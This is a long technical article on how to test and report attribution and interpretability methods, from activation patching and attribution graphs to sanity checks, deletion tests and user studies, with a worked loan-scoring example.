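Whether a component is detected can depend on the metric. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the probability of the correct name. Token replacement had already reduced that probability to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The head's effect was −0.022, just short of the −0.027 threshold for counting as unusual, so Zhang and Nanda's test missed it. They did detect the head when they used the difference between the two names' logits, which has no such lower limit.

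Both papers prefer this logit difference, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can also rise when a patch damages the model. In the invented example, a patch that removed the model's preference between Paris and Rome would raise the difference from −2 to 0. That would count as restoring a third of the effect, although the patch added no information about Paris. Checking the two logits separately would show whether "Paris" had risen or "Rome" had merely fallen.

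Some experiments patch several layers together. Zhang and Nanda found that this typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. The score belongs to the whole group, so a user can't assign it to the middle layer.

### Components that compensate, and components that lower the score

A component can have a small measured effect because others make up for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in GPT-2 small. When Wang's team disabled a name mover, a head that copies a name, a backup head that normally contributes little began to copy the name instead. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called such self-repair the "Hydra effect" and found that it replaced about 70% of the lost contribution.

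Suppose a head adds 2 points to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", and later heads add an extra 1.4 when it is disabled. The lead then falls only from 4 to 3.4, so noising measures a loss of 10% of the six-point difference, although the head contributes 33%. The 10% is correct as the effect on the output, but it underestimates the head's contribution.

A user can find the missing 1.4 points in two ways. The residual stream is a sum, so the user can calculate what each head adds directly to the logit difference, apart from a final scaling step. The user can also use path patching, which copies an activation so that it affects only one chosen later component and the backup heads don't change.

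Wang and colleagues' 2022 study also found heads that consistently work against the correct answer, including the one that the probability metric missed. If copying such a head's original activation into the altered run lowers the difference from −2 to −3, its effect is −1/6. The negative score means this head favours "Rome" over "Paris" more in the original run than in the altered one. The head is not necessarily a flaw, because the score covers only these prompts and the head may help with other text.

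Negative components make it hard to judge whether researchers have found the whole mechanism. Suppose the helpful components add 12 points and the harmful ones subtract 6, for a net effect of 6. A list that captured half of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful components would also total 6, so it would appear complete. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an unsolved problem. One option is to measure any deviation from the model's full output, whether it helps or hurts, but that also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

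### Attribution graphs

Whole heads and MLPs are often hard to interpret because each does many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, breaks the computation into smaller units. The researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using units, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper calls these units features, but they are also called latents to avoid confusion with the model's inputs. Researchers look at the texts that activate a latent and give it a label such as "Texas".

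An attribution graph connects the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the possible next tokens. The strength of the connection from latent s to latent t is

A(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

A latent with activation 3 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the target latent's input. The contributions into a latent add up to its total input, so the graph satisfies a form of completeness at every latent. Because the weight is a gradient, each contribution is gradient times input, with an inactive latent as the baseline. When a connection is negative, the source reduces the target's input.

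To make these sums exact, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt. They also add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The result matches the original model perfectly on that prompt, but the match is no evidence that the graph is right, because the error nodes guarantee it. Without them, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases. (These were cases that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.)

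A connection can score near zero because the method holds attention fixed. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show. In another example, the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traced the answer "B" to the "B" in the prompt but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

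Inactive latents can also matter. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" latents that familiar names suppress, so a model may invent an answer because these latents stayed inactive. The graph omits inactive latents by default, but the user can look for them by comparing a prompt that contains a known name with one that contains an unknown name.

The graph also depends on how heavily the user prunes it. For one acronym prompt, strict pruning left 27 nodes and lenient pruning left 236. The small graph scored 0.58 and the large one 0.87 on a measure of how much of the important input is explained by latents rather than errors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to the Qwen-3 models, computes connections for only the 7,500 most influential latents, before any pruning for display. A connection may therefore be missing because the software never computed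 it.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by switching off latents in the original model. The predicted influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good support for using the graphs to decide what to test, but many individual connections could still be wrong. The original model and its replacement responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew over more layers, especially in the size of the effects.

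Later work with smaller open models supports the method in part. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, now including researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode, reported that several groups had reproduced many of the findings. This is not a fully independent check, since the original team took part. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2 activated "Texas" latents and then latents for saying "Austin", but it also used direct shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. In many other graphs, error nodes kept the researchers from tracing the important paths.

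*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, raises a similar concern about an earlier method by Marks and colleagues, which also connects latents into circuits. The circuits those researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's performance on the task. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the readable part depended on a part that nobody had interpreted. This is why a report should state how much of an effect passes through error nodes, although the 0.21 figure does not apply to Anthropic's graphs.

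Even a graph without errors describes only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues give addition as an example of what a user can miss. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task instead show something like a lookup table, with separate latents for different combinations of numbers.

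## Testing a reading before relying on it

Even a carefully worded reading can be wrong about the model. The scores may depend mostly on the input image, for example, or the ranking may miss a feature that the model relies on. Four kinds of test can reveal such problems:

| Test | What it takes | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights or the training labels | A randomised copy of the model, plus retraining for the labels | The scores depend on what the model learned | The scores cannot support claims about this model |
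| Remove or insert features by rank | Many runs of the model for each input | Replacing the top-ranked features changes the output quickly | The ranking is poor, or the replacement is unsuitable |
| Plant a known cue | A modified dataset and a newly trained model | The method can find a cue of this kind | The method can miss a cue that the model uses |
| Query the model about one claim | A few runs designed for that claim | The claim holds for the values tried | The claim is wrong for this input |

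The amount of computation needed generally rises over the first three rows. A direct query may take only seconds to run, but someone has to design a new one for each claim.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that compare a network's attribution maps with those from an altered version of it. The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The second trains a new copy of the network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. In the experiments, these copies fitted over 95% of their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a map barely changes in either test, it cannot show what the original network learned.

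The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depend on how you compare the maps. After randomisation, people could still see the shape of a bird, and rankings by absolute score stayed similar. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the input (with a zero baseline), so the black background of a handwritten digit scores zero whatever the weights are, and the map keeps the digit's outline. Sarpong and Commey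 list both methods as passing, but a user who looks only at unsigned heatmaps could reasonably conclude that they fail.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the test also depends on the data. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object for each network, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation therefore passed this version of the test, which is less demanding because a map can highlight the right object and still show little more than its edges.

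Binder and colleagues (2023) criticised randomising layers from the top down, and Hedström and colleagues (2024) explored ways to repair the test. One problem with this order is that the lower layers still respond to edges and shapes while only the upper ones are random, so some similarity between the maps at that stage does not indicate a bad method.

Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found that the maps changed greatly, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test can't show this, because a pattern of random dots generated from the weights would also change completely with new weights, and it would explain nothing. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. They list no randomisation results for LIME or the common SHAP algorithms, so a lender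 who uses these would have to run the test, for example by shuffling the repayment records and retraining.

### Removing features in order of rank

A deletion test replaces features one at a time, starting with the highest score, and records the model's output after each step. A better ranking makes the output fall faster, so a lower sum of the recorded outputs is better. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so a higher sum is better.

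The loan model shows how much the replacement matters. For the applicant with income 3, debt 1 and a guarantor, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and occlusion with a zero baseline all rank income first, the guarantor second and debt third. The gradient puts the guarantor first and ties the other two. The table removes income before debt in that case:

| Replacement values | Scores after removing income, guarantor, debt | Scores after removing guarantor, income, debt |
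|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, −1, 0 (sum −1) | 1, −1, 0 (sum 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | 2, 1, 1 (sum 4) | 1, 1, 1 (sum 3) |

The gradient does worse than the method it is compared with when the test replaces features with zeros. It does better when the test replaces them with the values of the person with income 2, debt 1 and no guarantor, because that person's income is already at the cap.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in real networks. They compared 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 image classifier using 11 replacements, including noise, a constant value, local averages and shuffled pixels. The replacement strongly affected which attribution method did best on the deletion test, both for ResNet50 and for a vision transformer, a different type of network.

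The insertion rankings for ResNet50 were more stable, but for a bad reason. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, as measured by the network's internal activity. The test therefore mostly gave high scores to methods that quickly made the image resemble the training data again. Most of the deletion score came from more realistic images.

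Picard and colleagues also study linear models, where the cause is easy to see. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all give the best possible order. Adding noise to a feature changes the output by the weight times the noise, so the feature's own value no longer matters. The gradient's order is then the best one if the noise lowers the features on average. The paper draws the same conclusion for noise between 0 and 1, but that noise raises the features, so reversing the gradient's order gives the best deletion score. The broader point still holds, because the replacement determines which order scores best.

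They propose a replacement specific to each network. An optimiser searches for an image that produces zero activity just before the network's final layer, so that the image carries no evidence for any class. Using this image removed more information than the usual replacements did and kept the images closer to the training data. The result is not very surprising, because both measurements depend on the same internal activity that the optimiser sets to zero. It also does not show that the new replacement ranks attribution methods correctly. They warn, too, that the optimiser may not find the best image.

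Realistic replacements can leave the evidence in place. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a generative model fills in the deleted background, it adds more snow, which the classifier can still use.

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores, so they can't help someone decide whether debt should get 0 or −0.5. Another measure that Sarpong and Commey describe, infidelity, also tests the sizes. In a simple form, it removes some features, compares the sum of their scores with the actual fall in output, and averages the squared difference over many such removals:

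infidelity = average of (sum of removed scores − fall in output)²

If the test removes one feature of the loan application at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and Shapley values have 0.17. If it removes each of the eight possible combinations of features (including none) equally often, occlusion has 0.25 and Shapley values have 0.13. Occlusion better predicts the effect of removing a single feature, while Shapley values better predict the effect of removing several. A user should therefore choose removals that match the claim being tested, and report them with the result.

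### Retraining after the removal

Deletion can mislead partly because it gives a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed removing the top-ranked features from the whole dataset and retraining the model. If accuracy falls sharply, the features were important. They found that many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute much of this problem to negative scores. A part of a bird that fits "kite" but fits another species even better may score negatively for "kite". The test removes the highest-scoring parts first, so this part stays in the picture. The retrained network can then use it to recognise kites, which keeps accuracy high even if the original scores were correct.

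Copied features cause a similar problem, because the retrained model can switch to the copy of a field that the test removed.

Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the highest-scoring features instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They combine it with a second test that removes the features with the largest absolute scores. The gap between the two accuracy curves measures how well a method separates relevant from irrelevant features. These are the results for two networks trained on ImageNet photographs, where higher is better:

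| Method | ResNet50 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated Gradients did well on the first network but hardly better than a random ranking on the second. Cai and colleagues suspect that the poor result came from long flat stretches along the path or from effects that cancel out. A good result on one type of network is therefore only weak evidence that the method will work on another.

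They also argue that their tests are sound because Integrated Gradients beat the plain gradient on small datasets, as theory predicted. But they filled the removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may have favoured that method. Someone who doubts the theory would also want evidence for the tests that does not assume Integrated Gradients should do better.

### Planting a known cue

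A more direct test is to train a model that has to use a particular cue and then see whether the method finds it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues did this with photographs of similar-looking birds. They assigned the labels at random, so the birds' appearance no longer predicted the label. They then altered every image that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring it or changing its brightness. A network could do better than chance only by detecting the alteration.

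Without random labels, a network might ignore the watermark and recognise the birds instead. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier benchmark that paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds. A network trained on those images could also classify them accurately from the animals alone, although the benchmark's designers had assumed that it used only the background.

Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%, so they must have relied almost entirely on the altered region. A perfect map would give that region nearly 100% of the total absolute attribution. None of the five methods tested came close consistently. When the region covered 40% of the image, a random map would give it 40% of the attribution, and SHAP, the best method, gave it an average of 69%.

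According to MIT News, the study also found that the methods detected a watermark more easily than the absence of one. Absence matters because a network that has learned "watermark means class A" can also use a missing watermark as evidence for class B. A correct map for class B then highlights an empty corner, which a reader could easily mistake for an error.

Casper and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in networks, triggers that make a network give a wrong answer chosen in advance. They compared the maps from 16 attribution methods with a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods beat a simple edge detector most of the time, but only occlusion consistently beat a blank map.

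Both studies use strict measures. Suppose an image consists of 100 squares and the cue covers 4 of them. A map gives each of these 4 squares a score of 0.8 and each of the others 0.05. The cue is easy to see because it is 16 times as bright as the other squares, yet it receives only 40% of the total attribution. The map's total distance from the correct mask is 5.6, compared with 4 for a blank map. Failing these tests shows that a method spreads attribution over irrelevant pixels, but a person might still find the cue.

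A method can also pass for the wrong reason. *Feature salience* checks for this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, prepared in three ways:

| Training images | Watermark on dogs | Watermark on cats | Accuracy from the watermark alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| No watermark | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In the last case, the watermark appears only on the test images. The study concludes that the explanations depend more on a feature's visual salience than on its usefulness for the task. A test with only the confounded images could therefore make a method seem to have found the shortcut when it would have highlighted any conspicuous mark. The other two versions are needed for comparison, although a network may still use the balanced watermark as a suppressor.

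Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for planting cues in text. The tester adds a telltale word to the training texts, verifies that the model uses it, and then checks whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. Sarpong and Commey point out that the planted cue has to resemble the problem the user is worried about. A method that finds a watermark may still miss a subtle change in brightness.

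### Asking the model about the claim

When a map suggests that a model uses a particular cue, the user can often test this without the map. Suppose a heatmap of an X-ray highlights a timestamp in the corner. The user can add the timestamp to 100 images that lack it, cover it on 100 images that have it, and compare the predicted cancer risks before and after each change. A large change in predicted risk confirms that the model responds to the timestamp. If the predictions stay the same, the map may be wrong, or the model may be getting the same information from another mark on the image.

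Bilodeau and colleagues recommended such queries for predicting the effect of a change. They are most useful when the claim names one feature and a realistic alternative value. One query, with debt set to 0 and everything else unchanged, tests the claim that paying off the debt would not raise the loan applicant's score. The score stays at 2, so the claim holds as long as the applicant still has the guarantor.

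But people can only query cues they have thought of. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason for using attribution maps, since people rarely know all the artefacts in a dataset. If the map misses a cue, nobody will think to test it, so a missed cue is more dangerous than a false alarm, which a query can expose.

### When methods disagree

Users often compare several methods as an informal test. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most judged disagreement by the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought score sizes from different methods could not be compared directly.

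Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants and loan applicants, news texts, and photographs. These are some of the rank correlations:

| Data | Methods | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| News texts | LIME with the other methods, on average | 0.27 |
| News texts | Kernel SHAP with the other methods, on average | 0.11 |
| Photographs, scored by region | LIME and Kernel SHAP | 0.90 |
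| Photographs, scored by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

Sarpong and Commey report a median correlation below 0.5 for this comparison. In the study's main text, Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial when the correlation is below 0.5, so the figure is a threshold, not a measured median. A single median would also hide most of what they found, because the correlations range from almost 0 to 0.9.

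On the two tabular datasets, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Much of this pattern arises because the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. A low correlation between them therefore does not mean that either is wrong.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of explanations selected because the explanations disagreed. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky when the goal is to find out whether the model works in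 an unexpected way.

Of the 19 participants who described their daily work, 14 encountered disagreements in it. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb to resolve these, and five had no clear way of doing so. The sample is small, and 12 of the participants had also taken part in the interviews, so these counts cannot be used to estimate how common these habits are.

Sarpong and Commey offer a more systematic procedure:

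1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with many more steps or samples.
4. Call the disagreement real only if the first three steps do not account for it.

The loan applicant's debt illustrates each step:

| First score for debt | Second score for debt | What accounts for the difference |
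|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (Shapley value for the score) | 0 (Shapley value for the decision to approve scores of 1 or more) | Step 1: different outputs |
| −0.5 (Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0)) | 0.5 (Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 2, 0)) | Step 2: different baselines |
| −0.5 (Integrated Gradients, exact) | −0.25 (Integrated Gradients, two steps) | Step 3: approximation error |
| −0.5 (Shapley value) | 0 (occlusion) | None of the first three steps |

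Step 2 will probably resolve many cases, since Koenen and Wright attributed most disagreement to baselines. A sensitivity sweep already provides the figures needed for step 3.

In the last row, both methods explain the score, use the same three features, replace missing features with zero and give exact results, so by this procedure their disagreement is real. Neither attribution is wrong, though. Occlusion removes the debt only from the full application, while the Shapley value averages the debt's effect over every order in which the features can be added. After step 3, a user should also check which comparisons each method makes and how much weight it gives them.

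Four queries settle what the lender can tell the applicant:

| | Debt 1 | Debt 0 |
|---|---|---|
| With the guarantor | 2 | 2 |
| Without the guarantor | 1 | 2 |

The lender can say that the debt does not lower this applicant's score while the guarantor remains, but would lower it by one point without the guarantor. This is more useful to the applicant than an attribution of 0 or −0.5, and the lender does not have to decide which method is right.

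## Writing the interpretation statement

An applicant who receives an explanation may see only a bar chart with three numbers. The lender has to decide which of its choices and checks to describe beside the chart. Studies of how people misread such charts help the lender decide.

### How people misread attributions

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted income from US census data. They built six common problems into the task. For example, they set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Each participant had a printed tutorial and used either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature and so can be plotted directly.

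Only four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong with age, and only one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three names. On average, they found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant didn't know why age 38 had such a strong effect but decided that it made sense because the plot showed it.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, as they should, but no less confidence in the explanations. They were also just as willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds considered the model more ready than not.

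All participants had access to a tutorial, but few could accurately describe what the plots showed. The study had no comparison group without a tutorial, so it can't show how much the tutorials helped. It does suggest that a separate document is not enough and that the key information should be next to the scores. One participant complained that SHAP's plots showed values "with no context for what they are".

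Confidence is a poor sign that a reader has understood. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports that, across 3,735 cases in which analysts worked with a model, Shapley explanations consistently raised the analysts' confidence without improving their performance. Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners or lay users misused explanation tools or trusted them too much.

### Whether accompanying text helps

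*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested different kinds of help accompanying explanations in an online experiment with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. The participants saw explanations of a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Half saw SHAP scores, and the other half saw plots of how the prediction changed as one feature varied.

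Within each half, one group received only a brief note about what the explanation showed. A second group could also ask a chatbot questions, and it told them when the explanation couldn't answer a question and why. The third group's chatbot did the same, then provided another explanation that did answer the question.

All participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. Four of the questions could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". These are the results for SHAP:

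| Correct answers | Brief note | Limits explained | Limits explained, then question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Four answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Six unanswerable questions | 37% | 50% | 73% |

The last row follows from the other two. People given only the brief note drew an unsupported conclusion or chose another wrong answer on nearly two thirds of the unanswerable questions. A description of what the scores mean therefore also needs to cover what they cannot show.

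The chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the groups with the brief note, so the extra time may explain some of their improvement. It can't explain much of the difference between the two chatbot groups, which took about equally long. Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, whereas it would have fallen if the chatbot had simply taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often in general.

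A written statement can't answer readers' questions as a chatbot can, so its author has to anticipate them. In interviews that Xuan and colleagues held before the experiment, nine lay people examined SHAP scores for one applicant. All nine correctly identified the features with the largest scores. But four also used the scores to infer what would happen if a feature increased, and three used them to decide what the applicant should change. A statement for applicants should therefore cover the effect of changes before, say, the axioms that the method satisfies.

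Adding a second chart without an explanation may not help. When the interviewees saw three kinds of explanation side by side, some used the new charts to confirm a mistaken reading of an earlier one. This evidence comes from only nine people. The online experiment had no group that received the second explanation without a description of the first one's limits, so it is uncertain how much each contributes.

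Xuan and colleagues advise against listing every limitation at the start, because readers would have to work out which ones matter to them. That is a good reason to keep the reader's statement short and put the full technical details in a separate record.

### Two proposed checklists

Sarpong and Commey provide a model for the technical record. They offer their ten-item checklist as a proposal and not as an agreed community standard. It asks for:

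1. the model, its training data and the explained output
2. what counts as a feature, and any changes made to the scores for display
3. the baseline or background distribution
4. the value function or the distribution of altered inputs
5. the path or sampling method
6. the axioms that the method does and doesn't satisfy
7. the approximation error, number of samples and random seeds
8. the result of a sanity check, such as randomising the model's weights
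9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known ways in which the method could fail in this setting

The checklist by Moshkovitz and colleagues is for explainability papers in general. Its five points are a precise aim tied to a use and an audience, claims that an experiment could refute, a suitable test of faithfulness, a concrete application, and a test with people in the intended setting. They concede that perhaps no single paper meets all five, but they give examples showing that each is achievable.

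The table compares both checklists with the six questions that Freiesleben and König want the inventors of new methods to answer:

| Question | Ten-item checklist | Five-point checklist |
|---|---|---|
| What is the method for, and how should people apply it? | Missing | Aim and application |
| When does the model allow a clear reading? | Partly, in items 1 and 10 | Missing |
| How do the settings affect the reading? | Items 3, 4, 5 and 7 ask for the settings but not for their effect on the reading | Missing |
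| What do high, near-zero and negative scores mean? | Missing | Missing |
| How does the explanation guide actions? | Missing | Partly, in the application and the test with people |
| When is another method better? | Partly, in item 10 | Missing |

None of the ten checklist items covers the purpose of the explanation, although one stated goal of the checklist is to let readers decide whether an attribution suits their question. The first block is called "Specifying the Question", but its items cover the output, the features and the baseline. Someone could report all three without saying who needs the explanation or what they will do with it.

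Moshkovitz and colleagues leave the opposite gap. They criticise methods such as LIME for having settings with no stated meaning, but their five points don't include reporting the settings. A paper could follow both checklists in full and still not explain what a score of −0.5 means.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate their checklist with a credit-risk model made of boosted decision trees. The entry records that TreeSHAP explains the probability of default, that there are 14 features, and that the background is 1,000 rows of the training data. It also reports an infidelity of 0.012 and a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. Another researcher could reproduce much of the calculation from these details.

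A loan applicant would learn much less. The output is the probability of default, so a positive score counts against the applicant, but the entry leaves this out. A reader used to scores where higher is better could take every reason for rejection as a point in the applicant's favour.

The entry reports no sampling error because TreeSHAP's calculation is exact, but if the 1,000 rows are a sample from a larger training set, another sample would give different scores. The entry's warning that interventional Shapley values understate the joint effect of the two correlated features isn't true in general. In a linear model, the two scores add up to exactly the change from replacing both features together.

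Both checklists also require evidence that the interpretation is correct, which the six questions leave out. The requirement that claims be refutable is especially useful when writing the statement. "Debt is an important factor" is hard to refute, but anyone with access to the model can test "paying off the debt would leave the score at 2".

### How often applied papers test their explanations

The review by Mainali and Weber, in which 81% of applied papers did not evaluate their explanations, gives some idea of current practice. Papers that relied on existing software did worst:

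| Source of the explanations | Papers | Not evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP library | 102 | 92 (90%) |
| LIME library | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| Several methods, such as SHAP and LIME | 19 | 13 (68%) |
| New method | 49 | 33 (67%) |

The review counted any experiment on the quality of the explanations, including a case study, so its standard was not especially strict. Mainali and Weber did not count how many papers reported the baseline, background data or seeds. A paper might report every setting without testing its explanations, or test them without naming the background data, so the 81% doesn't measure how often readers have enough information to interpret the scores.

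The SHAP and LIME figures may partly reflect a belief that the inventors of a popular method have already done the necessary testing. In Kaur and colleagues' study, one participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". But the inventors can't test a method on every model people will later apply it to.

### What the author and the user of a method owe

Freiesleben and König think that inventors should drop a method if they can't name any situation in which it would help someone. Authors and users of methods could divide the responsibilities like this:

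| Subject | The author of the method should state | The user of the method should state |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | At least one purpose, with evidence that the method serves it | The purpose in this case and the intended readers |
| Model | The conditions under which the scores have a clear reading | Whether this model and its data meet those conditions |
| Settings | What each setting changes and how to choose it | The values chosen, the reasons, and how much the scores vary |
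| Scores | What high, near-zero and negative scores mean in general | What these scores mean for this case, in its own units |
| Actions | Which decisions the scores can support | What these readers can and can't conclude |
| Alternatives | Which questions need another method | The answer from that other method, if readers are likely to ask |

The developer of a Shapley method can explain what a negative score means in general, but only the lender can add that a particular loan applicant's guarantor cancels the effect of the applicant's debt.

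If the author has not explained what the scores mean and the user can't work it out from the formula, it is safer to report the results of direct queries and leave the attribution out.

### A statement for the loan applicant

This statement is for the applicant with income 3, debt 1 and a guarantor. The lender uses Shapley values with an all-zero baseline:

> These numbers show why our formula gave you a score of 2, when an application with no income, debt or guarantor scores 0. They don't explain our decision. They are exact Shapley values, averaged over all six orders of adding the three items. We checked the formula but have not tested whether it predicts repayment. **Income (+2)** adds 2 points, the most it can. **Debt (−0.5)** takes away 1 point without a guarantor and nothing with one. **The guarantor (+0.5)** adds 1 point by cancelling the debt, and nothing if there is no debt. A number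 near 0 would not mean that the formula ignores an item. Your score is 1 point higher than that of someone with income 2, debt 1 and no guarantor, entirely because of your guarantor. These numbers don't predict the effect of a change. For example, paying off your debt would leave your score at 2. If you ask, we can test other changes by entering the new values.

The second comparison is there because it changes which item ranks first. The last paragraph answers the question that Xuan's interviewees most often got wrong and names a better method for similar questions.

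For a trained model, the lender would also have to report any sampling error and the results of the earlier checks of accuracy, retraining and unrealistic inputs. This could easily double the length of the statement. An applicant's version needs to include only what changes how the scores are interpreted, such as a debt score whose sign varies between retrained models. The rest can go into the ten-item record for an auditor or researcher.

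The lender can test the statement before using it by giving it to a few people who resemble the applicants and asking them questions like those in the online experiment. One question could be whether an applicant who lost the guarantor would lose half a point (the correct answer is a whole point). Another could be whether income matters most for every applicant, which nobody can tell from these numbers. If readers often get a question wrong, the lender should rewrite the sentence it tests, even if they say it was clear.

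### Correcting a misleading sentence

Sarpong and Commey quote three misleading sentences that they say have appeared in published applied papers, without naming the papers. One contains a common mistake: "Increasing feature i by 1 unit would change the prediction by φᵢ units."

For the loan applicant's income, this becomes "Increasing income by 1 unit would raise the score by 2." But increasing income from 3 to 4 would leave the score at 2, because income is already above the cap.

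The sentence presents a feature's share of the difference from the baseline output as the effect of changing that feature further. Even in a linear model, this is correct only if the feature is exactly one unit above its baseline or has a weight of zero. The sentence also leaves out the baseline, so a reader can't spot the mistake from the sentence alone.

A correct version would be: "Compared with an application with no income, debt or guarantor, this applicant's income of 3 adds 2 points to the score. Raising the income to 4 would add nothing." The first sentence states the attribution, and the second states the result of a separate query to the model.
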